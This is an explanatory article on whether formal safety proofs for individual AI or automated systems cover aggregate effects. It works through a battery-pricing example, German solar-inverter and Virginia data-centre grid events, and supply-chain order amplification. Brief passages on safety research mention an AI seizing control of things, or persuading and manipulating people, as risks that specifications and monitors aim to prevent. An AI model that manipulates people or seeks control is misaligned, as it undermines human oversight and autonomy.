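# Aggregate economic and social effects of provably safe automation

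## What a safety proof covers when people are left out of the model

Provably safe automation comes with a mathematical argument for its safety. Engineers describe the machine's surroundings in equations or code, write down which outcomes are acceptable, and prove that the machine keeps to them. Some aircraft controllers, railway systems and critical software already have such proofs. Since 2024 a group of AI researchers has pressed for the same for advanced AI, including AI that would help run power grids and supply chains.

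A safety proof normally covers one machine, but many machines that are each harmless alone can together move prices, change what work employers pay for, or make a network unstable. These are aggregate effects, meaning changes that many systems cause together and none causes noticeably alone. Whether proofs about separate machines give any assurance about aggregate effects depends largely on what engineers include in their model of the machines' surroundings. Engineers leave out people more often than anything else.

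### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

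One example is a home battery that is connected to the power grid, stores 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and charges or discharges at 5 kilowatts (kW). Every half-hour, a small program called the controller decides whether to buy electricity, sell it or wait.

In the physical part of the world model, half an hour of charging adds 2.5 kWh to the store, and half an hour of selling removes the same amount. In the economic part, the electricity price is an external input that can take any value but stays constant within each half-hour. The battery's actions do not affect the price, a condition economists call the price-taker assumption.

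The specification has two clauses. The battery must always hold between 1 and 9 kWh, to protect its cells. It must also never buy power in a half-hour when the price is above £50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), because a high price is a sign that power is scarce.

The controller buys only when it holds 6.5 kWh or less and reads a price of £50 or less. It sells only when it holds at least 3.5 kWh. With these rules, the verifier can prove by induction that the battery never leaves its storage limits. Suppose the battery starts a half-hour within them. If it buys, it ends with at most 6.5 + 2.5 = 9 kWh. If it sells, it ends with at least 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 kWh. If it waits, its charge doesn't change. In each case it ends the half-hour within the limits. The price clause also holds, because the controller buys only at £50 or less and the price in the model cannot rise before the half-hour is over.

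Real systems are seldom this simple, so Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker results than a full proof. One is a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. In harder cases, they accept an estimate of that probability that converges on the true value as the computer runs for longer.

Their definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. The battery's specification has no clause about what the neighbours pay for electricity, so their bills don't count as relevant, and the model can omit them without breaching the definition.

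### Reasons for leaving people out

Engineers have built world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues think hand-built models may not be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. In that case, a machine would have to learn or write the model.

They expect that many applications will need a model of human behaviour in any case. They also doubt that anyone can build one that is both readable and highly accurate, since a model that good would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose using a nondeterministic model, which lists the behaviours a person might show without giving them probabilities, so that a proof must hold for all of them. An engineer could then combine very strict models of the sensors with looser models of the social surroundings in one system.

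The same paper describes an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely, which lets its makers infer something about its failure rate. That inference no longer holds if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The paper uses this example to argue against relying on testing, but it is an equally strong objection to a proof whose world model assumes that human drivers have fixed habits.

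When Skalse presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, a commenter worried about how much depended on the world model. Skalse answered that useful specifications would need a model of the physics around the AI system and perhaps of human behaviour, "though it would probably be better if this can be avoided". Elsewhere Skalse gave reasons to think it often can be. A cryptographer can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it, and an engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate.

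This is a fair reply for the specifications Skalse had in mind, such as a guarantee that an AI system never copies itself to an outside computer. It is much less convincing for specifications that involve prices. The price at which a battery buys electricity, unlike the strength of a bridge, depends on how many other batteries are buying.

Dalrymple also has a safety reason for keeping people vague in the model. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposed penalising an AI system for pushing the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. This penalty gives the system a reason to seize control of irrelevant things to make sure they go as predicted. To prevent this, Dalrymple would leave the model deeply uncertain about human decisions, without assigning them probabilities. If the system cannot predict what people would have done, its best way to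 limit the worst-case divergence from that course is to leave them alone.

In a comment on that post, Dalrymple (davidad) added that somebody could misuse the scheme by replacing this ignorance with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting system might then try to persuade people, so the model should stay "largely agnostic about human behavior". Another commenter was unsure how this would work in practice. Anything an AI system does to reach its goals has side effects on human lives, and the scheme has to allow those while ruling out propaganda.

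Dalrymple returned to the matter in the forum discussion of the 2024 paper, in a reply included in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. Dalrymple wrote that until someone works out how to fully align AI with human values, the most capable systems should have no mental influence on people except through "the system's pre-agreed goals being achieved in the world". Under this rule, an AI system could plan a railway and people could form their own opinions of it, but the system could not persuade them to want one. Joe Collman, another participant, objected that a malicious system might still manipulate people indirectly.

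Collman was thinking of deliberate manipulation, but automation can also influence people through prices and jobs without manipulating anyone. Suppose a fleet of batteries achieves its agreed goal, and electricity becomes cheaper at six in the evening. Families cook and heat their homes at different times, and a factory moves its shifts. A power station that used to make its money on winter evenings closes, and its staff look for other work. These effects on people come only from achieving the agreed goal, so the rule permits all of them. In reply, Dalrymple looked forward to "world-changing GDP growth" from AI in narrow, agreed uses. Growth on that scale would greatly change prices and jobs.

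Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. Ammann's examples include electrical grids and supply chains. The approach is a poorer fit for problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers averages those actions out. That exception matters for the grid, as the arithmetic below shows.

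### From grid balancing to cybersecurity

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the UK's Safeguarded AI programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, launched it in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in backing.

In the founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out to show AI with quantitative guarantees outperforming existing operations in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains came first on the list of candidates, ahead of clinical trials and mobile networks. Dalrymple favoured problems that are "known in principle", where the main difficulty is the number of components, and "predictable in principle", where small initial errors do not make the forecast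 useless.

As part of the safety argument, Dalrymple reasoned that governments and companies would agree to confine superhuman AI within guaranteed systems only if the wait was under 15 years and the income in the meantime was over 5% of what unconstrained AI could yield. This plan requires guaranteed systems to spread widely through the economy, so its success would bring aggregate effects.

The thesis made some allowance for effects that cross from one field to another by calling for connected models, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand for power in a grid model. But it also called for specifications that focus particularly on "harm that might be caused from within the system itself", and a rise in everybody's electricity price is hard to place within any one system.

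In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced the end of the programme's machine-learning strand, which was meant to develop specialised AI to write world models and find proofs. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. Existing application projects, including SAILS, were still to be completed. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

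Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In May 2026, Ammann used a new thesis, again titled *Safeguarded AI*, to redirect the £18 million once meant for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy and supply chains remain under consideration for later, as the tools mature, and the thesis still estimates the benefits in such fields at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. It also includes macroeconomic modelling, but under scientific models, where Ammann does not aim for certified autonomy and suggests that checking may have to shift from correctness to consistency.

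Nobody yet runs AI systems with full guarantees at a scale that would affect a market, but the logical difficulty does not depend on anyone doing so.

### One battery and two hundred thousand

The price-taker assumption is never exactly true, because every purchase adds a little to demand. Suppose the battery's designers tolerate an error of one penny per MWh, and each extra megawatt (MW) of demand in the region raises the price by 2 pence per MWh. One battery draws 5 kW (0.005 MW), so it raises the price by a hundredth of a penny per MWh, which is well within the tolerance.

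Now put the same controller into *N* homes. If *p*₀ is the price before any battery charges, *s* is the rise in price for each extra megawatt, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the amounts that the batteries draw, the price is

*p* = *p*₀ + *s* × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ).

The proof for one controller treats the price, *p*, as an external input, but in the formula *p* depends on the actions of all the controllers, including that one. If the price starts at £45, every controller reads a price below £50, and those with room in their batteries start to buy.

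| Batteries buying | Extra demand | Rise in price per MWh | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 MW | £0.0001 | £45.00 |
| 100 | 0.5 MW | £0.01 | £45.01 |
| 50,000 | 250 MW | £5 | £50 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 MW | £20 | £65 |

The designers allowed for one battery to raise the price by a penny, but a hundred batteries together raise it by that much. With more than 50,000 batteries, the price passes £50 and every battery buys at a price its specification forbids. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the price will not move, which became false when other people bought the same product.

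The clause about the cells still holds because its proof covers every possible price. The store stays between 1 and 9 kWh whatever the market does. Such guarantees are a real advantage of nondeterministic models. But no clause covers the neighbours, who are paying £20 per MWh more than before.

The price jump can also repeat. In the next half-hour every controller reads £65 and waits, so the price drops back to £45. In the half-hour after that they all buy again, and the price keeps rising and falling until the batteries are too full to charge.

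A stricter tolerance does not solve this. If 200,000 batteries must keep the total error to a penny, each can raise the price by only a 200,000th of a penny, and the battery in the example is 2,000 times too powerful for that. The right tolerance also depends on *N*, which depends on next year's sales.

The designers also cannot count on the batteries' decisions averaging out. If each battery tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, most of the purchases and sales would cancel, and the typical net demand from 200,000 of them would be about 2.2 MW, enough to move the price by four or five pence. That cancellation requires independent decisions, but these batteries all follow the same price, and the £20 rise comes entirely from their acting together. Ammann's view that grids suit the approach is sound for their physics, but it needs more support where thousands of owners, or their machines,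 respond to one signal.

Specifications that measure harm against a world in which the system had done nothing make matters worse, though they look as if they should help. Ammann's thesis gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to that world. Switching off one of the 200,000 batteries lowers the price only from £65 to £64.9999, so by this measure no battery does noticeable harm and all 200,000 would pass.

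Dalrymple and colleagues allow for faulty world models by noting that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A battery that makes 17,520 half-hourly decisions a year, with a one-in-a-million chance of model error each time, would keep its guarantee for the year with a probability of about 98%. But the error in the example occurs whenever enough batteries buy at the same time, rather than rarely and at random, so ε rises towards one as more batteries are sold.

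They also recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong and, if it finds them, switches to a simple backup controller. This is sensible for one battery, but the monitors in 200,000 identical batteries would all detect the unexpected price at about the same moment. If the backup rule is to stop charging, the safety feature creates a new disturbance by removing 1,000 MW of demand from the grid at once.

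A single operator that controlled the whole fleet or grid could partly solve this problem by putting the price formula into its world model and proving something about the total effect. Dalrymple and colleagues favour specifications for the full system for related reasons, since it can be easier to define a safe car than a correct object detector. This helps where one organisation is in charge, but batteries, delivery firms and trading programs usually belong to many owners, none of whom is responsible for their combined effect.

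### Three kinds of aggregate effect

So far, the only people in the example are those who pay the bills. The devices react to one another: batteries change the price, which in turn changes what batteries do. Such effects can take milliseconds on a power network or weeks in a supply chain. They are the most promising effects to cover with a proof, because the other devices run on code or follow known physics, and an engineer could in principle put a thousand copies into the world model.

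Human responses to automation, such as buying, selling, hiring or changing habits, are harder to model. If batteries make night-time electricity dependable and cheap, households may buy so many electric heaters to run at night that the price rises. An owner who expects batteries to cover the evening peak may close a gas plant, which leaves the region short of electricity in a windless week when the batteries are empty. A model can list possible responses without predicting which will occur. But a short list may omit the response that matters, and a long one may include so many that no controller is safe against them all.

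Work and institutions change more slowly still. Control-room engineers retire and their employer does not replace them. Regulators write market rules assuming that batteries will be available. After ten years the specification may be out of date, because someone set its £50 scarcity threshold for a grid that has since changed. Each decision along the way may look safe, and it is hard to say in which half-hour a monitor should have raised the alarm.

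The seven cases below stand in for AI with full guarantees. They range from solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, to factory robots, and several involve more than one kind of effect. In each case, somebody had a local guarantee, meaning an assurance that covers one system and takes its surroundings as given.

These guarantees differ considerably in strength. A formally verified lending system had machine-checked proofs about its code and comes closest to what Dalrymple and colleagues ask for. Hedging programs in the stock market relied on a theorem about an idealised market. The inverters had device certificates based on tests. For pricing software, the only guarantee may be that it complies with a rule against agreements between competitors. A bad outcome among certified inverters is weaker evidence about proofs than a bad outcome around verified code, because a test is more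 likely than a proof to miss an ordinary defect in the device.

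## Solar inverters and data centres that disconnect from the grid together

The frequency of an alternating-current grid is the number of cycles the current completes each second. The target is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Large power stations contain heavy generators that spin in step with the grid. These generators speed up and the frequency rises when power stations supply more power than customers use, and the reverse happens when customers use more. Grid operators therefore keep reserves, mostly power plants that can raise or lower their output within seconds.

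The frequency is practically the same all over a connected grid. In *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage lines, describes a grid that stretches from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey. Apart from differences that last a few seconds at most, devices in Lisbon and Warsaw measure the same frequency, so it can synchronise them just as the price synchronised the batteries.

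A solar inverter measures this frequency and disconnects if it strays too far, mainly for safety. If a fault or a repair crew cuts a street off from the main grid on a sunny day, the panels on its roofs could keep the wires live. The panels will rarely produce exactly what the houses use, so the frequency in the street soon drifts and the inverters disconnect, which protects anyone who touches the wires. Disconnecting also helps the wider grid a little when the frequency is high, because a high frequency means there is too much power.

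### The German 50.2 Hz rule

Until 2011, Germany required generators on the low-voltage network, which included most solar panels, to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A device certificate provided the local guarantee that an inverter would comply. To test this, a laboratory could raise the frequency at the inverter's terminals and check that it disconnected on time.

The rule was harmless while few homes had panels. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) reports that when a cable exporting up to 2,000 megawatts (MW) fails, the frequency rises by at most about 0.135 Hz. At that ratio, a 10-kilowatt inverter that switches off lowers the frequency by less than a millionth of a hertz. Three thousand of them lower it by about 0.002 Hz, which helps slightly because 50.2 Hz is too high.

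Generous subsidies then made solar popular. By 2012 Germany had about 25,000 MW of solar capacity, of which about 14,000 MW was set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. Panels seldom all produce their maximum at once, and in its 2014 study ENTSO-E counted 6,000 MW of installed capacity as about 4,500 MW of actual output. On that basis, the German panels with the old setting might produce 10,500 MW on a bright day. European operators size their fastest reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation, so losing all these panels at once could remove three and a half times as much power as the reserve could replace.

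Such a loss would begin with too much power on the grid. At the ratio above, a frequency of 50.2 Hz corresponds to a surplus of about 3,000 MW. If 10,500 MW of solar then disconnected, the surplus would become a shortage of 7,500 MW and the frequency would fall sharply. Other small generators were set to disconnect at 49.8, 49.7 or 49.5 Hz, so they would deepen the shortage as the frequency fell. At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts to cut off customers. ENTSO-E simulated this sequence and found that, with the old settings and high output from small generators, the frequency fell too fast for the first round of customer cuts to stop the collapse.

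*The German 50.2 Hz problem*, an account by the testing and certification company DNV, describes a "yo-yo effect" that could follow a mass disconnection. When the frequency returns to normal, all the inverters reconnect together, push it back above 50.2 Hz and shut down again.

This was unlikely on an ordinary day. The ENTSO-E assessment of 2012 found that routine disturbances raised the frequency by up to about 0.15 Hz, mostly in the morning and evening, when solar output is low. Two together could push it past 50.2 Hz, but that was improbable around midday. But shortly before midnight on 13 December 2011, the frequency climbed to 50.16 Hz within half an hour without any fault, and the assessment did not rule out a similar rise in daylight.

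The serious danger was a rare accident that split the grid. On 4 November 2006 the continental grid broke into three parts. One had too much power, and its frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. Wind farms there disconnected and reconnected without central control, which brought some areas close to collapse. Another part had too little power, and automatic equipment cut off almost 19,000 MW of demand. ENTSO-E judged that the same accident with the solar capacity of 2012 would have ended in a total blackout.

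That blackout never happened. The evidence that it could have comes from calculations and from how the wind farms behaved in 2006. The 2012 document was, by its own description, a preliminary overview. ENTSO-E checked its later simulation against measurements of real disturbances, but chose pessimistic assumptions where it was unsure. The retrofit may have prevented a catastrophe, or the accident needed to trigger one might never have happened on a sunny day. The operators hardly needed to know which, given how much damage a continental blackout would do.

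### Replacing one threshold with many

New German inverters followed better rules from 2011, but hundreds of thousands of old ones were already installed. Network operators and the solar industry worked out what to do about them in the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011).

For about a third of the systems, the study recommended a gradual reduction instead of the sudden stop. Suppose 10,000 MW of solar is running and each inverter cuts its output by 4% for every tenth of a hertz above 50.2 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, the grid loses 400 MW instead of 10,000 MW. If the surplus is larger, the frequency keeps rising and the inverters cut more, until production and demand balance.

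The other two thirds would still stop suddenly, but at thresholds that varied with the type of inverter. If 10,000 MW of inverters have thresholds spread evenly between 50.3 and 51.3 Hz, each further rise of 0.01 Hz disconnects only 100 MW, which for the grid is almost the same as a gradual reduction. The study also set conditions for reconnecting, such as the frequency falling back to 50.05 Hz and a wait of 60 seconds.

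Staggering protects the grid because inverters with different cut-off frequencies don't all disconnect at once. A test of one inverter can establish little about this protection, since its certificate doesn't record how its setting differs from the others. An inverter that stops at 50.7 Hz is no safer than one that stops at 50.2 Hz, and if every owner in Germany had chosen 50.7 Hz, the inverters would still have disconnected together, at a higher frequency.

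The work covered about 315,000 systems with a capacity of about 9,000 MW. It excluded systems installed before September 2005 and those of 10 kilowatts or less, the size of a typical family roof. Technicians had to visit most sites because usually only much larger systems could be changed remotely. In the study's projection, they would convert 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month for three years, at a total cost of €65 million to €175 million. Choosing a different setting at the factory would have cost almost nothing, while changing it afterwards was projected to cost about €200 to €560 per system.

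ENTSO-E calculated in 2014 that no more than 4,500 MW of output, or about 6,000 MW of installed capacity, should be able to disconnect at 50.2 Hz across the continental grid. But after the German and Italian retrofits, about 8,200 MW of installed capacity would still disconnect at that frequency, some of it wind and other small generators. ENTSO-E therefore asked other countries to change their settings too.

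DNV concludes that engineers should test systems as well as components. Its preferred method connects a real device to a computer simulation of the grid, and it believes this would have revealed the problem in advance. DNV has a commercial interest in such tests, but the point is sound if the simulation accounts for how many other inverters there are, because a single inverter on a simulated European grid would have passed the test.

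### Three sudden losses in Virginia

The same kind of failure has occurred three times in northern Virginia, with data centres in place of solar panels. Data centres draw power rather than supply it, so when many disconnect together, generators suddenly produce too much and the grid's frequency rises instead of falling. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines.

For a data centre, the local guarantee is a design promise to the owner that the servers will keep running. Computers and their cooling equipment tolerate only small changes in voltage, so each site has an uninterruptible power supply that instantly switches the servers to batteries or a flywheel when the voltage dips. Diesel generators start if the outage lasts. Switching early makes sense for the owner, because a needless switch to backup costs almost nothing and a crashed server hall costs a great deal.

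The first large loss came on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards, describes it in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about seven in the evening, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line against lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Most short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves, so utilities have equipment that briefly disconnects the line and then reconnects it. Because this damage was permanent, the equipment's three attempts from each end of the line resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

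About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid, none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment. Many sites would have reconnected by themselves within moments, but others had a control scheme that counts voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the scheme moves the site to backup power until a person switches it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then disconnected for hours.

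The grid coped easily, with its frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz and settling in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage when lines are heavily loaded. A similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, which operates the largest US grid, serving Virginia and much of the region between Washington and Chicago.

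The third event was more than twice as large. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's findings and a timeline from Dominion Energy, the local utility.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, tries at once to reconnect, and disconnects again |
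| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line tries again and fails |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switch to backup power |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end makes a last attempt, then stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW switch to backup power |
| 07:57:40 to 07:59:55 | Capacitor banks disconnect, and other equipment comes on to lower the voltage |

The data centres that disconnected at 07:56:33 were protecting themselves against a failing line. The second wave, a minute later, had a different cause. Brian Starling of Dominion told PJM's operating committee that the first disconnections raised the voltage, which led more data centres to disconnect to protect themselves.

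Engineers describe such chains by their loop gain, the size of each disturbance as a fraction of the one that caused it. If the whole second wave was a reaction to the first, the loop gain was 1,099 divided by 2,970, or about 0.37. At that rate, each wave would be smaller than the last, and a third would have removed about 400 MW. The timeline shows no third wave, and by then equipment and operators were lowering the voltage. With a loop gain of one or more, each wave would be at least as large as the last until no data centres were left to disconnect.

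In total, about 3,800 MW left the grid, slightly less than the sum of the two waves in Dominion's preliminary figures. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. The standard allows 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

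None of these events caused a blackout, and in August 2026 PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. By November, when asking the federal regulator for new rules, it called the same kind of event a serious threat. The growth in size gives some support to the stronger wording. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong". Companies had copied successful designs from site to site, so the sites reacted alike. Protection engineers normally set devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait, but the thousands of similar devices in Virginia had no such order. The effect on the grid was much the same as with the German inverters, although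 their common threshold came from a rule rather than from copying.

### Rules for staying connected

The usual remedy is a ride-through standard, which requires equipment to stay connected during a disturbance of a given depth and length. PJM agreed voluntary guidelines for wind and solar inverters in 2019, after some had disconnected too readily. Texas has applied ride-through requirements to large computing sites since 1 August 2026.

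Federal action began on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, when 3,800 MW disconnected. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). The order gave NERC until 31 December to submit a first set of standards for data centres and similar sites, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for the next set. NERC was already working towards the December date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered.

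NERC (2026) accepted comments until 18 September on its draft standards, which covered how sites connect, what data their owners supply, and how owners coordinate their protection systems with the grid's. The drafts had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

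NERC's first set does not specify the depth or length of dip that a data centre must withstand. Wharton expects that requirement in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM (2026) proposed its own ride-through requirements in a filing of 16 November. These would apply to sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

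That is plausible, since the line's protection worked correctly and each dip was brief. Compliance will be harder for some sites than for others. Savalia warns that some existing equipment cannot ride through such dips and that other sites need new software from their suppliers or design changes that take years.

A ride-through standard could also create a new common threshold. If it requires sites to stay connected down to a certain voltage, and every designer sets the equipment to disconnect just below it, a slightly deeper dip will disconnect them all. Ordinary faults would no longer cause trouble, but a rare one could cause more than before. The German retrofit avoided this by spreading the thresholds out. A minimum requirement allows owners to do the same but gives no individual owner a reason to.

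### The proof that nobody had to write

None of these failures depended on how people respond to automation. In July 2026, the second wave came 91 seconds after the first fault, and the devices that disconnected were following fixed settings. A world model of the event has to include those settings, the power each site was drawing and the physics of the grid, but not a theory of human behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues considered very hard to build.

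For the German inverters, part of the missing proof is simple addition. Let *P*ᵢ be the most power that generator *i* can produce and *f*ᵢ the frequency at which it stops. The certificate for generator *i* shows only that it really does stop at *f*ᵢ. The grid needs a limit on the sum:

for every frequency *f*, the total of *P*ᵢ over all generators with *f*ᵢ = *f* must be at most *R*,

where *R* is the largest sudden loss that the grid can survive. ENTSO-E's limit of 4,500 MW of output plays this role at 50.2 Hz. When every generator has the same threshold, the total is the entire fleet. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because thresholds that lie close together can still set each other off, and finding *R* takes a model of how the frequency moves. Proving stability for a whole grid is considerably harder, and it belongs with the general methods for proving things about many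 systems at once.

An engineer could have worked out on paper how the Virginia counting scheme would behave. The utility's equipment would try to re-energise a damaged line several times, and the first three voltage dips would span 16 seconds. Many data centres would disconnect from the grid after three dips in a minute. A permanent fault on that line would therefore disconnect them every time, as long as the dips were deep enough to be counted.

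People affect the outcome in one way, by deciding how many devices to buy, but a proof does not have to predict their purchases. It can be limited to a stated number of devices, and someone can then keep count and give warning before that number is reached. Keeping count proved difficult in Europe. ENTSO-E complained in 2012 that information about small generators was scattered, and its 2014 inventory found capacity that it had previously missed.

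Responsibility was also divided. Local network companies in Germany had shaped the disconnection rules to suit their own networks, at a time when those networks only consumed power. Manufacturers were responsible for their inverters, and owners for a few kilowatts each. The high-voltage operators had to keep the frequency stable but did not write the rules for rooftop equipment. ENTSO-E protested in 2012 that the causes of such problems were "beyond the responsibility of ENTSO E" and that it lacked effective means to control them. Even after everyone had agreed on the retrofit, legal questions about the necessary regulation delayed it by about six months.

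In Virginia, the utility chose how often to try re-energizing a damaged line, and data-centre owners and their suppliers chose when to disconnect from the grid. Neither side had a duty to check its choice against the other's. After the 2024 loss, NERC listed as an open question whether large consumers should register with it, which would make them subject to its standards. They were still outside its registration rules in spring 2026, when NERC (2026) drafted an alert on computing sites to cover the gap until new standards were ready.

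Under the new federal scheme, owners of large sites will have to register and supply the data that grid planners require, including when their equipment disconnects, which disturbances it can ride through and how it reconnects. A planner with those settings and the utility's own could calculate, before the next fault in Virginia, how much load would disconnect.

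## Inventory planners that amplify each other's orders

Many shops, wholesalers and factories use software to set how much stock they order. Like the inverters and data centres, these programs react to one another, but they do so through orders over weeks rather than through frequency or voltage over seconds.

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders varied considerably and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. The executives called this the bullwhip effect, according to *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on its causes by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. The term now applies to any supply chain in which orders vary more at each step from the customer back to the factory.

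### The order-up-to rule

A common way to automate ordering is the order-up-to rule. Every week the planner sets a target, which is the stock that should last until an order placed today arrives. It counts the goods in the warehouse and those already on order, and orders whatever is missing. The usual target is

target = *L* × *m* + *z* × *s*,

where *L* is the lead time (the number of weeks between placing an order and receiving it), *m* is the forecast of weekly demand, *s* is the typical error of that forecast over the whole lead time, and *z* sets the safety margin.

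Suppose a shop sells 100 crates a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and an order takes two weeks to arrive. If sales in different weeks are independent, two-week sales average 200 crates, with a standard deviation of about 14. If sales are also normally distributed, a target of 223 crates keeps the probability of running out before the delivery at about 5%.

The local guarantee here is a theorem about one firm. It holds if demand follows the assumed pattern and the supplier always delivers on time.

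The rule can also be optimal, meaning that it costs the firm least. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates firms that pay 0.5 a day for each unit in stock and 1.0 for each unit owed to a customer. Adding a unit to the stock saves money only while the probability of a shortage is above one third, so under the cheapest plan a firm runs short about a third of the time. By this calculation, each firm should hold a safety stock of two units. But when Joo and colleagues searched for the cheapest settings with four firms connected in a chain, three of the firms needed four units, because their suppliers sometimes ran short and delivered late. The calculation had left out these delays because it took the supplier as given, as the home battery did with the price.

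### How forecasting amplifies orders

If the planner knows the average demand and never changes its target, it orders each week what the shop has just sold. The supplier then sees the same demand as the shop. In practice, planners have to estimate average demand, and they update the estimate as sales come in.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out what this updating does to orders. In their simplest case, the forecast is the average of the last *p* weeks of demand. When a new week enters the average, the week from *p* weeks earlier drops out, so the forecast changes by the difference between the two divided by *p*. The target has to cover *L* weeks, so it changes by *L* times as much. The planner replaces what it sold and also makes up the change in the target. If *D*ₜ is demand in week *t*, its order is

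*q*ₜ = *D*ₜ + (*L*/*p*) × (*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₋ₚ) = (1 + *L*/*p*) × *D*ₜ − (*L*/*p*) × *D*ₜ₋ₚ.

Because demand in different weeks is independent, the variance of the orders is the variance of demand multiplied by

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

With a five-week average and a two-week lead time, this comes to 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. If customers buy 10 crates more than usual in one week, the shop orders 14 more, and five weeks later it orders 4 fewer than usual.

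The formula is exact only without a safety margin (*z* = 0). With one, the planner also keeps re-estimating its forecast error, and the formula becomes a lower bound. The amplification is smaller if high sales in one week tend to be followed by high sales in the next. The derivation also assumes that firms can return excess stock free of charge, which few suppliers would accept, but Chen and colleagues report that simulations without this assumption gave similar results.

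In a chain of four such firms, the wholesaler sees only the shop's orders, forecasts from them and amplifies their variation again, as does each later firm up to the factory. Each firm multiplies the variance by at least 2.12, so the variance of the factory's production orders is at least 20 times that of customer demand.

| Firm | Each firm sees only its customer's orders: lower bound | The same, exact value | Every firm sees final demand |
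|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 37.7 | 9.3 |

Applying the equation for *q*ₜ four times gives the exact values, which are higher because the shop's orders are not independent. A large order tends to lead to a small one five weeks later, and the wholesaler's planner amplifies that pattern too. If customer demand has a standard deviation of 10 crates, the factory's orders average 100 crates with a standard deviation of about 61. They would be negative about one week in twenty, so the assumption of free returns is no longer harmless.

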